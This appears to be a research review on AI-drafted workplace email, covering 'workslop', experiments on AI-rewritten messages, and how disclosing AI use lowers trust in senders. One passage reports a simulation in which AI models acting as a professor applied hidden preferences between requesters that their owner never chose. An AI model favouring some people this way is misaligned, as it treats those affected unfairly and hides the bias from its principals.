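BetterUp also sells a coaching platform, and its summary of the survey ends with an advertisement that presents the platform as a way to build the human skills that prevent workslop. This may explain why the company promotes the $9 million figure so heavily and mentions the 20 minutes only in passing. It doesn't make the data wrong, and the involvement of a Stanford laboratory is reassuring.

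### What recipients think of the sender

About half of the recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before. Forty-two percent saw the sender as less trustworthy and 37 percent as less intelligent. Nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again.

These answers don't show that using AI damaged the senders' reputations, because workslop is bad work by definition. Most of us would think less of a colleague who sent us a useless report, whether or not a chatbot wrote it. The low opinion may also have come first, since someone who already thinks poorly of a colleague may be quicker to decide that the colleague's work came from a chatbot.

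The answers suggest that the effects can continue after the recipient has fixed the material. One Microsoft employee told Choudhuri and colleagues about being "on guard for any future work" from people who send such material. A recipient who starts double-checking everything from one colleague spends time on it even when the later work is fine, and a per-incident estimate would not include that time.

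### Why people send workslop

In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026), Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock blame management more than the people who send workslop. Respondents said they sent poor work mainly because they had too much to do. Forty-one percent said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. Niederhoffer and colleagues argue that overworked employees under such orders use AI partly to show compliance. One company president described being pushed to increase AI use "with no clear vision".

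In the survey, people were more likely to send workslop if they had high trust in AI, little control over how they used it, encouragement from their organization, or a workplace where speaking up felt unsafe. High trust is a plausible cause, because someone who expects the output to be right has less reason to read it.

People who trusted their teams reported sending less workslop. The survey asked them about their teams and their own behavior at the same time, so it can't show that trust "reduced workslop by 61%", as the article claims. People in trusting teams may also have lighter workloads or better managers, which could explain the difference. Vague orders to use AI still seem likely to contribute to workslop, since they reward employees for using the tool whether or not the result helps anyone.

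It is also unclear how many people regularly send workslop. The 53 percent includes anyone who said at least some of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Axios reported that 18 percent of AI users made what sounds like the same admission. One in ten respondents said at least half of their AI-generated work fit the description. So many people seem to send workslop occasionally, while a much smaller group sends a lot of it.

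### A field experiment with 16,880 emails

*Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 121 employees of six companies sent 16,880 work emails over three weeks. The researchers observed what recipients did, whereas surveys rely on what recipients remember. Harel (2026), who interviewed Lazebnik for Israel's *TheMarker Magazine*, reports that the companies were in Israel, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine and worked in fields such as software and medical devices.

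Each employee sent emails under three conditions, in random order. They wrote some without AI, had GPT-5 rewrite others in a playful tone, and had it rewrite the rest in a professional tone. This let the researchers compare each person's emails across conditions. The playful versions could borrow from pirates or medieval theater, so an email might open with "Ahoy". GPT-5 could change only style and tone, and had to keep all facts, names, dates and requested actions.

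Rewriting emails with AI changed their tone slightly. Playful versions scored 0.068 points higher than unaided emails on a measure of positivity, and professional versions scored 0.041 points lower. But neither style had a detectable direct effect on how many emails recipients opened, how many they answered or how quickly they responded.

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik also compared more and less positive emails from the same sender. An email one point higher in positivity had 2.05 times the odds of being opened and 3.32 times the odds of getting a reply. According to Harel, recipients opened about 50 percent of the most negative emails and 67 percent of the most positive, and the reply rate was 14 percent for the most negative and 33 percent for the most positive. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik conclude that AI affects recipients indirectly, by changing the emotional tone of emails.

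That conclusion is weaker than the rest of the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of rewriting but not how positive each email was, which depended largely on its topic and recipient. An email offering a client a discount is more positive than one chasing an unpaid invoice, and the client has more reason to answer it. People also write more warmly to colleagues they get along with, who tend to answer anyway. Comparing emails from the same sender removes lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy senders, but not these differences between one person's emails.

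The result for opening emails is a good reason for doubt. People usually decide whether to open an email based on the sender's name, the subject line and perhaps a short preview, so most of the text can't influence that decision. If positive emails still get opened more often, part of the reason is probably the topic or the sender's relationship with the recipient.

Even if positivity did cause all the extra replies, AI rewriting would make little difference, because it changed positivity so little. For a playful email:

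> new odds of a reply = old odds × 3.32^0.068 = old odds × 1.085

If the normal reply rate were 25 percent, playful rewriting would raise it to about 26.6 percent. The experiment could easily have missed a change that small, so tone may still have a small effect, but a large one is unlikely. Harel's article claims that reply rates plunge when people ask AI to sound professional, but the randomized comparison found no such drop.

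This is reassuring for people who use AI to reword finished emails and worry that recipients will ignore them. It is much weaker evidence about workslop, because GPT-5 had to preserve every fact in a message that a person had already thought through, whereas a draft from a bare prompt lacks those facts. Opening and reply rates also don't measure how long a recipient took to understand an email, so Dana's reply asking "Which week?" would count as a success.

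### Whether people now receive more email

By making messages easier to write, AI could also burden readers with more of them. *2026 State of the Workplace*, by ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks how employees spend their working time, compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104 percent and on chat by 145 percent. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*, quotes the company's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads".

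The data come from activity logs, which are more reliable than people's memories, but they don't justify that conclusion. ActivTrak describes no comparison group, so anything else that changed over the same year could explain the increase. New employees, for example, may start using AI in their first months, just as they take on more work and get to know more colleagues.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. ActivTrak says time in work applications rose by 27 to 346 percent, depending on the category. If these categories covered the whole working day, a day of 8 hours and 44 minutes would have grown to more than 11 hours. But ActivTrak also reports that the average workday got 9 minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025, while the share of employees using AI rose from 53 to 80 percent. Either the categories cover only part of the day or the 10,584 people were unusual.

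57 percent of employees spent less than 1 percent of their working time, or about five minutes a day, in AI tools. Five minutes with a chatbot seems unlikely to double someone's email, although the figure may miss AI features inside email programs. ActivTrak also reports time rather than the number of emails, so people may have received the same number and spent longer on each.

In the randomized Copilot trial, by contrast, Dillon and colleagues found that workers with Copilot spent less time on email and read about nine fewer emails a week. But the trial is poorly suited to detecting a general rise in email volume, because people with and without Copilot worked at the same companies and got mail from the same colleagues. If Copilot users had started sending more, the extra emails would have reached both groups and largely canceled out in the comparison.

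In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, more than 90 percent reported no change in how many work emails they wrote, whether they used AI often or rarely. Developers aren't typical office workers, and few people count their emails, but the respondents would probably have noticed if the number had doubled.

The argument that volume will rise relies mostly on history. Daniel Angus, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, recalls that people expected email to end paper use in offices. In *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2001), Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper showed that paper use often increased instead, because digital tools made documents easier to produce and paper remained convenient for reading and annotating. Email also made it easier to send more messages to more people. Angus expects AI to intensify communication in the same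 way.

The comparison with email is only partly convincing. Email already removed most of the effort of sending a message, while AI reduces the effort of composing one. Short replies like "Thanks, got it" never took much effort to compose, so the effect should be largest for long texts that people previously wouldn't have bothered to write. Axios gives an example from the workslop survey, in which health care providers complained about patients sending long AI-generated reports that diagnosed their problems from fitness tracker data. A clinic could get many more of these without any visible change in the total number of emails.

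Researchers could settle the question by giving AI to everyone in some randomly chosen companies or departments and counting the messages and words sent in each. No one seems to have done this yet.

### When AI reads and answers the mail

Recipients now have AI too, and it can save them some of the time they lose to AI drafts. Dillon and colleagues suspect that summaries and searches explain why Copilot users got through their email faster. Managers saved time mainly by reading fewer emails, while other employees spent less time on each one.

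A summary can remove padding, but it can't add what the sender left out. If Outlook summarized the vague leave request, Dana still wouldn't know which week in April the employee wants off.

Sorting messages may become more important as writing improves. Angus observes that "when everything arrives polished, everything looks important", so readers lose one quick way to judge what needs attention. Software that ranks messages by sender, deadline or topic doesn't depend on polish in the same way. But readers then have to trust the ranking, because they can easily miss an important email ranked low.

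Phrasing can affect AI agents as well as people. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested agents on the same requests in different styles. On a test of carrying out tasks, their score for completing the required actions fell by about 11 points when the request was indirect and about 10 when it was formal. Direct, casual and wordy requests caused no statistically significant drop. The agents didn't take significantly more wrong actions with indirect or formal requests, so they seem mostly to have left required actions undone.

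These results come from instructions given to agents, so they may not apply to how agents interpret incoming email. If they do, the indirect politeness that AI often adds to emails could make those emails harder for the recipient's AI to act on. For example, "Please approve my leave for 12 to 16 April" would be a safer request than three sentences about hoping to take time off.

Agents that answer requests may also favor some senders over others. AlDahoul and colleagues had five models play a professor who receives requests for articles, data or a résumé. The models approved every request that came alone, but they showed clear preferences when they could grant only one of two. Three large models tended to favor people from poorer countries, while two small ones favored people from the Global North, the researchers' term for a group of mostly richer countries. This was a simulation, and real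 professors can usually send an article to both people. But it shows that an agent can look fair when it handles requests one at a time and still apply a preference its owner never chose. The rejected sender would have little chance of discovering that preference.

Mistakes can also spread through a company's records. Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport argue, according to The Next Web, that poor AI output causes "knowledge decay", in which errors build up in internal documents until employees no longer trust the documents. Holweg and Davenport haven't tested this in a controlled study, but it has become more plausible now that drafting tools search old emails and files for facts. If Gmail copies a wrong tour date from last month's AI-drafted update into this month's, the new recipient gets an error that neither sender typed.

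In some exchanges, perhaps neither the sender nor the recipient reads the text closely. Lazebnik told Harel about a badly written email from a senior industry contact, who admitted sending it without looking at it. Lazebnik often feels that exchanges with students are really with their chatbots. A Microsoft employee in the study by Choudhuri and colleagues feared that AI would both write and answer messages, and took this to mean "I'm not important enough for this person to actually write an email themselves".

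How much it matters that AI assistants are writing to each other depends on the message. If Dana's assistant asks the employee's assistant which week the employee wants off and gets the right dates from a calendar, nobody loses anything, and Dana doesn't have to send a second email. Someone still has to decide whether the team can spare the employee that week. A note of congratulations is different, because there is little point in one assistant sending it and another replying with thanks.

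## Why AI drafting lowers trust in the sender

Readers who learn that AI wrote a message usually trust the sender less, even if they think the message is good. The loss of trust is large when AI wrote an entire personal message, but small or undetectable when it only helped word an ordinary work email.

### Separating the belief from the text

Recipients of workslop are judging bad work as well as the use of AI. Experiments separate the two by showing people the same or nearly the same text and telling them different things about how the sender produced it. If two groups differ only in whether they believe the sender used AI, that belief must explain any difference in their judgments.

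In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project, and ChatGPT had produced all four. Some participants then read that Alex had written every word, and others that Alex had generated the whole email with a chatbot and changed nothing. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

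Participants who believed AI had written the email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than those who believed Alex had written it. That is a very large difference for a psychology experiment. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating from the AI group was lower than about 95 percent of the ratings from the other group.

The text itself doesn't seem to lower readers' trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rework six real posts from before 2020. They showed originals and reworked posts, without labels, to 214 people who used LinkedIn at least monthly. On average, participants trusted both kinds about equally, and they correctly guessed which ones AI had altered only 49 percent of the time. Readers found posts more trustworthy when the prompt had told the model to add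 an idea that wasn't in the original, although the model had invented the idea and they couldn't check it.

### Congratulations from a supervisor

The most detailed evidence about managers comes from an experiment published in 2025 by business communication researchers Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman. They surveyed 1,158 full-time US professionals who spent at least half their working time on a computer (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere, caring*). Each participant saw one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was either the participant or the participant's supervisor. AI's part ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt, and some participants could see the prompt.

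The table shows how many participants agreed with each statement about a supervisor's email. It combines Dolan's figures for authorship with those in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Statement | Low assistance | High assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is the author | 93% | 25% (prompt not visible) |
| The supervisor is sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
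| The message is professional | 95% | 69–73% |

Heavy AI use lowered supervisors' perceived sincerity much more than their perceived professionalism. Participants rated the heavily assisted emails no less effective, and sometimes slightly more effective. The figures in the university's announcement show that fewer people found managers' emails professional when AI had done most of the writing, although the announcement states that AI can make them more professional.

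Most participants said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI, even heavily, for this kind of email. An employee can find it acceptable for a busy manager to generate a congratulatory email and still not take it as a sign that the manager is pleased. Other participants were angry. One mid-career professional quoted by HR Dive objected that a manager who was also asking for more work "could not even be bothered to write the praise/request yourself".

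The experiment probably exaggerates how strongly employees would react in practice, because the researchers highlighted the parts that AI had written or edited, which a supervisor's real email would not do. The highlighting also means the experiment can't support the University of Florida's conclusion that employees "can often detect AI-generated content", and the LinkedIn readers could not detect it.

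An earlier study by the same two researchers found a milder penalty. They showed almost 900 professionals a correction, a congratulatory message or an apology, written by ChatGPT or by Google's Help me write. They told only some participants that AI had written the message. Alsup (2024) reports in *Should you use AI to write work emails?* that those who knew found all three ChatGPT messages less sincere and caring, but only one of the three Google messages. Participants still said they would be willing to send such messages.

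It isn't clear why the later study found a larger penalty, because the two studies differ in several ways. It may be because the later study asked people about their own supervisor, from whom they expect some personal attention. The difference between ChatGPT and Google shows that the wording matters even when readers know AI is involved. A label may hurt a gushing message more than a plain one, though the researchers didn't test this.

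### Judging one's own use more kindly

When Cardon and Coman's participants imagined sending the email themselves, they rated it about the same whether AI had helped a little or a lot. They judged heavier AI use more strictly only when the sender was their supervisor.

In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon's explanation is that employees assume they would read through their own draft and make sure it sounded like them, but imagine that the manager didn't take the time. This is partly a bias, but the two judgments also rest on different information. Senders know whether they are pleased with the team, while readers have only the email to go on, and a sender who means every word of an AI draft can easily forget this.

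The comparison also doesn't separate judging someone else from judging a superior, because the other person was always a boss. Employees might be more lenient toward a peer or someone who reports to them.

In the second experiment of a study led by Zoe Purcell, 765 US adults rated tools that alter text, speech or video. They considered AI use slightly more acceptable for others than for themselves, which suggests that people don't always hold others to a stricter standard (Setionago, 2026, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*). They also thought others were much more likely to use the tools, with an average rating of 71 out of 100, compared with 40 for themselves.

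These data are from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and "others" could mean anyone. Purcell's participants judged whether AI use was acceptable, while Cardon and Coman's judged whether a particular person was sincere. The gap between how people judge themselves and others may therefore have less to do with rules about AI than with what they conclude about a sender whose thoughts they can't see.

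### What readers conclude from AI use

One explanation for the penalty is that a chatbot removes most of the effort of writing. When a thoughtful message takes time to write, it is evidence that the sender considered the reader worth that time. Economists and biologists similarly argue that signals are harder to fake, and therefore more reliable, when they take more effort or resources to send.

A second explanation is sincerity: readers may doubt that the words reflect what the sender feels.

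Zhu and Molnar tested both in a second experiment, with 654 new participants and different messages, including a text apologizing for a canceled dinner. Participants who believed AI had written the message thought the sender had spent less time and mental effort on it, and that it reflected the sender's true feelings less accurately. Perceived mental effort and accuracy together statistically accounted for the whole penalty, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*.

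That result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers randomly assigned only the belief about AI. Participants reported their beliefs about effort and feelings in the same survey as their opinion of the sender, so someone who dislikes Alex for using a chatbot may rate Alex lower on everything. A better test would vary effort separately, for example by telling some readers that the sender spent half an hour revising the AI draft.

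Saved effort can't fully explain the loss of trust, because people mind it more on some tasks than on others. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies, with 3,935 British participants, on how people see those who hand tasks to AI. Using AI for a recipe or a schedule drew far less criticism than using it for a love letter, according to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. The researchers argue that low effort matters because people take it as a sign that the writer cares less about the task and what it represents. This would explain why few people resent a colleague who saves time on a meeting reminder.

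A third explanation is that AI drafting makes readers doubt the sender's competence. Some of Cardon and Coman's participants said that a manager should be able to write a simple email without help, and a few took heavy AI use as a sign of poor leadership.

All three explanations treat AI use as evidence that the sender is lazy, insincere or incapable. Khadpe and colleagues propose instead that AI use mainly makes the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. On this view, a reader who learns that AI helped with an apology becomes less sure that the sender is warm, without concluding that the sender is cold.

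### Thanks, apologies, boasts and blame

The two kinds of account make different predictions about unkind messages. If AI use counts against the sender, someone who uses it to write an accusation should look even worse. If AI use makes a message reveal less about the sender, the accuser should look no worse, and perhaps a little better.

In their first experiment, Khadpe and colleagues had 119 people read a text message from a friend, John, after a neighborhood event they had planned together drew harsh criticism. John either apologized or blamed the participant. For half the participants, the message carried a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write this way. From the answers, the researchers calculated how strongly the message pointed to warmth:

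> score = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

If a participant gives a warm person 9 and a cold person 3, the score is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message provides no evidence about whether John is warm or cold.

The apology scored 0.75 without the AI label and 0.50 with it, while the accusation scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it. On average, participants learned nothing about John's warmth from either message once they knew AI had helped. The change for the accusation was not statistically significant on its own, so the evidence that AI softens unkind messages is weaker than the evidence that it devalues kind ones.

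The second experiment added a thank-you message and a boast, and its 280 participants rated John's warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

| Message | No label | AI label | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.9 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.3 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.2 (not significant) |
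| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.1 (not significant) |

The label made John seem much less warm when he was being nice, but it didn't make him seem any colder when he boasted or assigned blame. With only about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction on boasts and blame. But it would almost certainly have detected a penalty as large as the one for apologies, so whether AI use makes people look colder seems to depend on what they write.

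The label lowered ratings of John's competence from 4.70 to 4.09 across all messages, almost half a standard deviation, with no clear difference between kind and unkind ones. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, the most common answer by far was that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons suggested that he didn't care about the recipient, so readers seem to have doubted his writing ability more than his intentions.

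This account fits partial help better than complete delegation. The label mentioned only "parts of this message", whereas Alex, in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, had AI generate a whole email and left it unedited. One participant called Alex "lazy and insincere", which goes well beyond being unsure. Some AI help probably makes a kind message less convincing, while readers probably take handing over the entire message as itself a sign that the sender doesn't care.

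If the account is right, AI could even protect people who have to send bad news. Khadpe and colleagues cite Hohenstein and Jung, who found that people held a partner less responsible for a conversation that went badly if they knew AI had been involved. The two researchers compared AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash. A manager criticizing someone's work might welcome that protection, but it would be less welcome to an employee who wants to know who is responsible for the criticism.

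### The replicant effect

Distrust can also depend on what other people are doing. In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate possible Airbnb hosts from profiles that human hosts had written. In the first experiment, half of the 389 participants believed that an AI system had generated every profile, and the other half believed that the hosts had written their own. Average trust was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups.

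In two further experiments, participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and people had written the others. This time, they trusted hosts less when a profile was labeled as AI-written or when they suspected that it was. The researchers named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. Participants also tended to suspect the same profiles, although AI had written none of them, so they apparently shared an idea of what AI text sounds like.

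When some hosts write their own profiles and others use AI, readers can compare them, and the hosts who used AI seem to have chosen not to bother. Readers learn nothing about a particular host from the use of AI if the website writes everyone's profile.

Later experiments show that readers can penalize a sender for using AI even when they don't see a mixture of AI-written and human-written text. Zhu and Molnar's participants each read a single email and still judged Alex harshly. Perhaps they compared Alex with other people, knowing that most still write their own thank-you notes. Another possible explanation is that Alex chose to use a chatbot, whereas the Airbnb system was part of the website. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell participants that a company's software automatically drafts all its managers' emails, and see whether the penalty disappears.

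Most workplaces are now mixed, but readers rarely know which messages AI wrote. Zhu and Molnar created this situation for a third group, who learned only that Alex might have used AI. Their opinion of Alex can be treated as an average of the two certain cases:

> opinion when unsure = (1 − p) × opinion if human + p × opinion if AI

Here p is the probability that AI wrote the email. The average opinion was 0.39 if Alex wrote it, −0.94 if AI did and 0.13 when participants were unsure:

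> p = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) = 0.20, or 20 percent

The researchers' figure, from unrounded data, is 19.4 percent. They consider the readers too trusting, because 46 percent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that 46 percent is a share of people rather than messages, and it includes anyone who had a chatbot fix one email. The share of all messages that AI writes from start to finish could easily be below 20 percent, so the readers may not have been too trusting.

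### How much help, and with what

The amount of help the sender gets from AI makes a large difference to trust. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) had 547 people read a work email or a social media post in favor of remote work. Participants then learned that the sender had written it alone, had used AI to refine and present their thoughts, or had left all of it to AI without any oversight. They rated the sender's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

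| Text | Written alone | Refined with AI | Written entirely by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

Trust in the sender of the work email fell slightly when AI was used to refine it, but the drop was not statistically significant. The same help clearly lowered trust in the author of the social media post, perhaps because people expect a post to be personal and an email to be practical. When AI had written the entire email, participants were also less willing to use its information in forming their own opinion, so AI drafting can affect how people judge the content as well as the sender.

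Cardon told USC Marshall that there is "almost no penalty" for a little AI editing. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* describes a similar result from Glikson and Asscher. Their participants found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but these effects were weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

These studies don't cover the intermediate level of AI use that produces many workplace drafts. An employee who types the main facts, reads the result and changes a sentence has done more than Alex but less than someone who uses AI only to refine their own text. The visible prompt in Cardon and Coman's experiment comes closer to this case, but it was short and the message's main purpose was to be personal.

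The message's purpose also matters, although the evidence for this is less consistent than people's stated opinions. Cardon and Coman's participants thought AI suited reminders and factual announcements better than praise or personal feedback. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders are most reluctant to let AI communicate for them about sensitive issues, partly because they feel their role requires them to show they care. If managers act on that reluctance, the AI-drafted messages that would most damage trust may be relatively rare.

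In *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022), participants read human-written product inquiries, party invitations and condolences, and were told different things about AI's role in writing them. Trust fell when they were told AI was involved, as in other studies. The researchers had predicted that people would trust a supposedly AI-written email less the more personal it was. Instead, participants trusted the senders of more personal emails more, whether or not they believed AI had helped.

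Despite this result, AI may still do harm in a condolence note. People probably trust anyone who sends condolences more than a stranger asking about tomato plants, and the AI label doesn't fully remove that advantage. In interviews, ten participants overwhelmingly rejected AI for very personal messages and described the sender as a "traitor". Still, the result is a reason not to rely only on what people say they would mind.

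### From imagined managers to real ones

Nearly all of these experiments use a single message from an imaginary sender, about whom readers know almost nothing else. A real colleague has a history. The scores from Khadpe and colleagues' first experiment give a rough idea of how much this could matter. A score of 0.75 means that readers thought a warm person three times as likely as a cold one to send the apology. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, which is a simplification, Bayes' rule gives:

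> new odds that the sender is warm = old odds × 3

If the reader considers a stranger 50 percent likely to be warm, an unassisted apology raises that probability to 75 percent. For a colleague the reader already considers 90 percent likely to be warm, the same apology raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. An AI-assisted apology, with a score of 0.50, leaves both probabilities unchanged. By using AI, the stranger therefore forgoes a gain of 25 percentage points and the colleague a gain of only 6. This comparison may understate the risk of repeated use, since a manager who sends only AI drafts gives new employees little chance to form a good opinion.

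In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) had employees of one company read answers from their CEO and from an AI trained on the CEO's earlier communications. The employees identified the source correctly 59 percent of the time. They found answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them, regardless of who actually had. According to *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking*, 105 of the company's 800 employees took part.

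Those employees may have attributed an answer to AI because they found it unhelpful. The researchers therefore ran a second study in which they labeled answers as AI-generated, and the label lowered ratings regardless of the true source. This supports the idea that believing an answer came from AI makes people rate it lower. The ratings were of helpfulness, though, so they don't show that employees trusted their CEO less afterward.

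*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* describes experiments with AI-suggested replies in chat. Dolan (2023) reports in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual* that people used more positive language and thought better of each other when they had the tool. But those who suspected their partner of using it thought worse of that partner. The researchers randomly assigned the tool but not the suspicion, so people may have become suspicious because the conversation was already going badly.

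Kelly, Goke and Winchester (2025), in *Supervisor use of artificial intelligence (AI) in email writing*, found a link between supervisors' use of AI for email and burnout among their subordinates. The link was mediated by how close subordinates felt to their supervisor, and it was significant only for people with moderate or high anxiety about AI. This doesn't establish that the emails caused the burnout, since distant supervisors may also be more inclined to use AI for email.

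Attitudes may change as more people use the tools. In Coman and Cardon's earlier study, frequent users of AI viewed AI-assisted writing more positively, and the Airbnb result suggests that AI use could lose its stigma once everyone does it. But Sahebi and colleagues' participants were fairly experienced with AI, averaging 5 on a 7-point scale, and still penalized the email written entirely by AI. Adjusting for experience didn't change the result.

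Cardon, by contrast, expects readers to become suspicious of everything once they can no longer recognize AI text. Zhu and Molnar looked for early signs of this by running their second experiment seven months after the first. Readers who received no information about AI were no more suspicious than before, and those who often sent AI-written messages were as trusting as everyone else.

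## Disclosing or hiding the use of AI at work

Readers rarely suspect AI in an ordinary message, so senders can usually decide whether anyone finds out. Telling readers that AI helped write a text tends to lower their trust in the sender somewhat. Senders who say nothing avoid this loss unless someone discovers the AI use, and then they may lose more trust than if they had disclosed it.

### What disclosure costs

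Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied disclosure in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment, as Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less.

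None of those three cases is a workplace message, but *I Use AI at Work*, which Schilke and Reimann wrote for the Mexican business school EGADE, reports the same effect for routine emails and application letters. The effect appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so readers don't seem to excuse a sender who had to disclose.

Trust still fell when the sender used softer wording, saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Sahebi and colleagues, in which refining a work email with AI made no significant difference. Their participants learned how every sender had worked, including those who used no AI. In ordinary correspondence, people don't usually mention that they wrote without AI, so a note about AI proofreading stands out and may make the reader wonder why the sender brought it up.

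Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the perception that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. People expect a person to do the thinking and writing, and a sender who discloses AI use reveals a departure from that norm. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they break legitimacy into three judgments: whether the sender's way of working is typical, whether the sender is committed to the job, and whether the work is authentic. In an experiment where participants read about an imaginary situation, disclosure lowered all three judgments, which together statistically accounted for the loss of trust. A second experiment showed the same pattern.

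This evidence is stronger for the existence of the penalty than for its proposed cause. As in Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, people who have stopped trusting someone may rate that person lower on everything. Commitment and authenticity also closely resemble the effort and sincerity that other researchers propose as explanations, so legitimacy may be a broader name for the same reactions.

### What colleagues think of AI users

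*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. The experiments studied how people judge someone they know uses AI, whether or not that person admitted it. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to consider them lazier, more replaceable, and less competent and diligent. They were also less willing to tell others which tool they had used.

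The second experiment suggests that their fears were justified. In it, 1,215 people rated employees who got help from AI, got help from a coworker or worked without help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups. The comparison with a coworker's help rules out the simplest explanation, that people look down on anyone who needs assistance.

In the third experiment, participants acting as managers chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, and their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer the candidate who did.

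In the last experiment, the penalty depended on the task. Participants judged AI users less suited to manual work, such as handwriting notes, but slightly better suited than others to digital work, such as sending personalized emails. This is only partly reassuring for office workers, because participants were judging who should do the job, and the people who receive the emails may still find them impersonal.

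Reif and colleagues think observers take AI use as a sign of laziness and low ability. Their participants didn't know the employees personally, and Reif told Dolan that the effect could be weaker for someone already known for working hard. The penalty may extend beyond opinions, as *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that people are less willing to help colleagues who work with AI.

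Researchers disagree about whether familiarity with AI reduces the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that it was smaller among people who liked technology or considered AI accurate, but not among those who used AI often. Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less likely to see AI users as lazy. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports an experiment in which machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew an LLM was involved.

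Many of those experts believed researchers should disclose AI use, so they may have taken disclosure as a sign of integrity. This fits the legitimacy account fairly well, because it suggests the penalty depends on what readers consider normal in their field. It's also a reason not to assume that results from one country or profession hold everywhere. The disclosure experiments that *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews all used American, Dutch or British participants.

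### When readers find out later

Trust fell furthest in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when someone else exposed the sender, for example after using an AI detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. Whether it is better for the sender depends on how likely discovery is. Silence costs less on average if:

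> chance of discovery × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure

Suppose disclosure costs one point of trust and exposure costs two. The sender then does better to stay silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 50 percent, which probably covers almost any single email. But people send many emails. If each one carries a 2 percent risk, the chance that at least one of 50 gives the sender away is:

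> 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent

A reader who catches one AI-drafted email may also start to doubt the sender's other 49. The numbers are invented, and the calculation covers only the sender's reputation, not whether the reader deserves to know. But it helps explain why people hide their AI use even though being found out is worse than disclosing it.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) tested how learning about AI use changes the opinion readers have already formed of an author. They gave 261 people in Japan texts ranging from a gratitude letter to an encyclopedia entry. Participants rated the supposed author, learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, saw those sentences highlighted and rated the author again. The stated percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, although AI had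 written all the texts.

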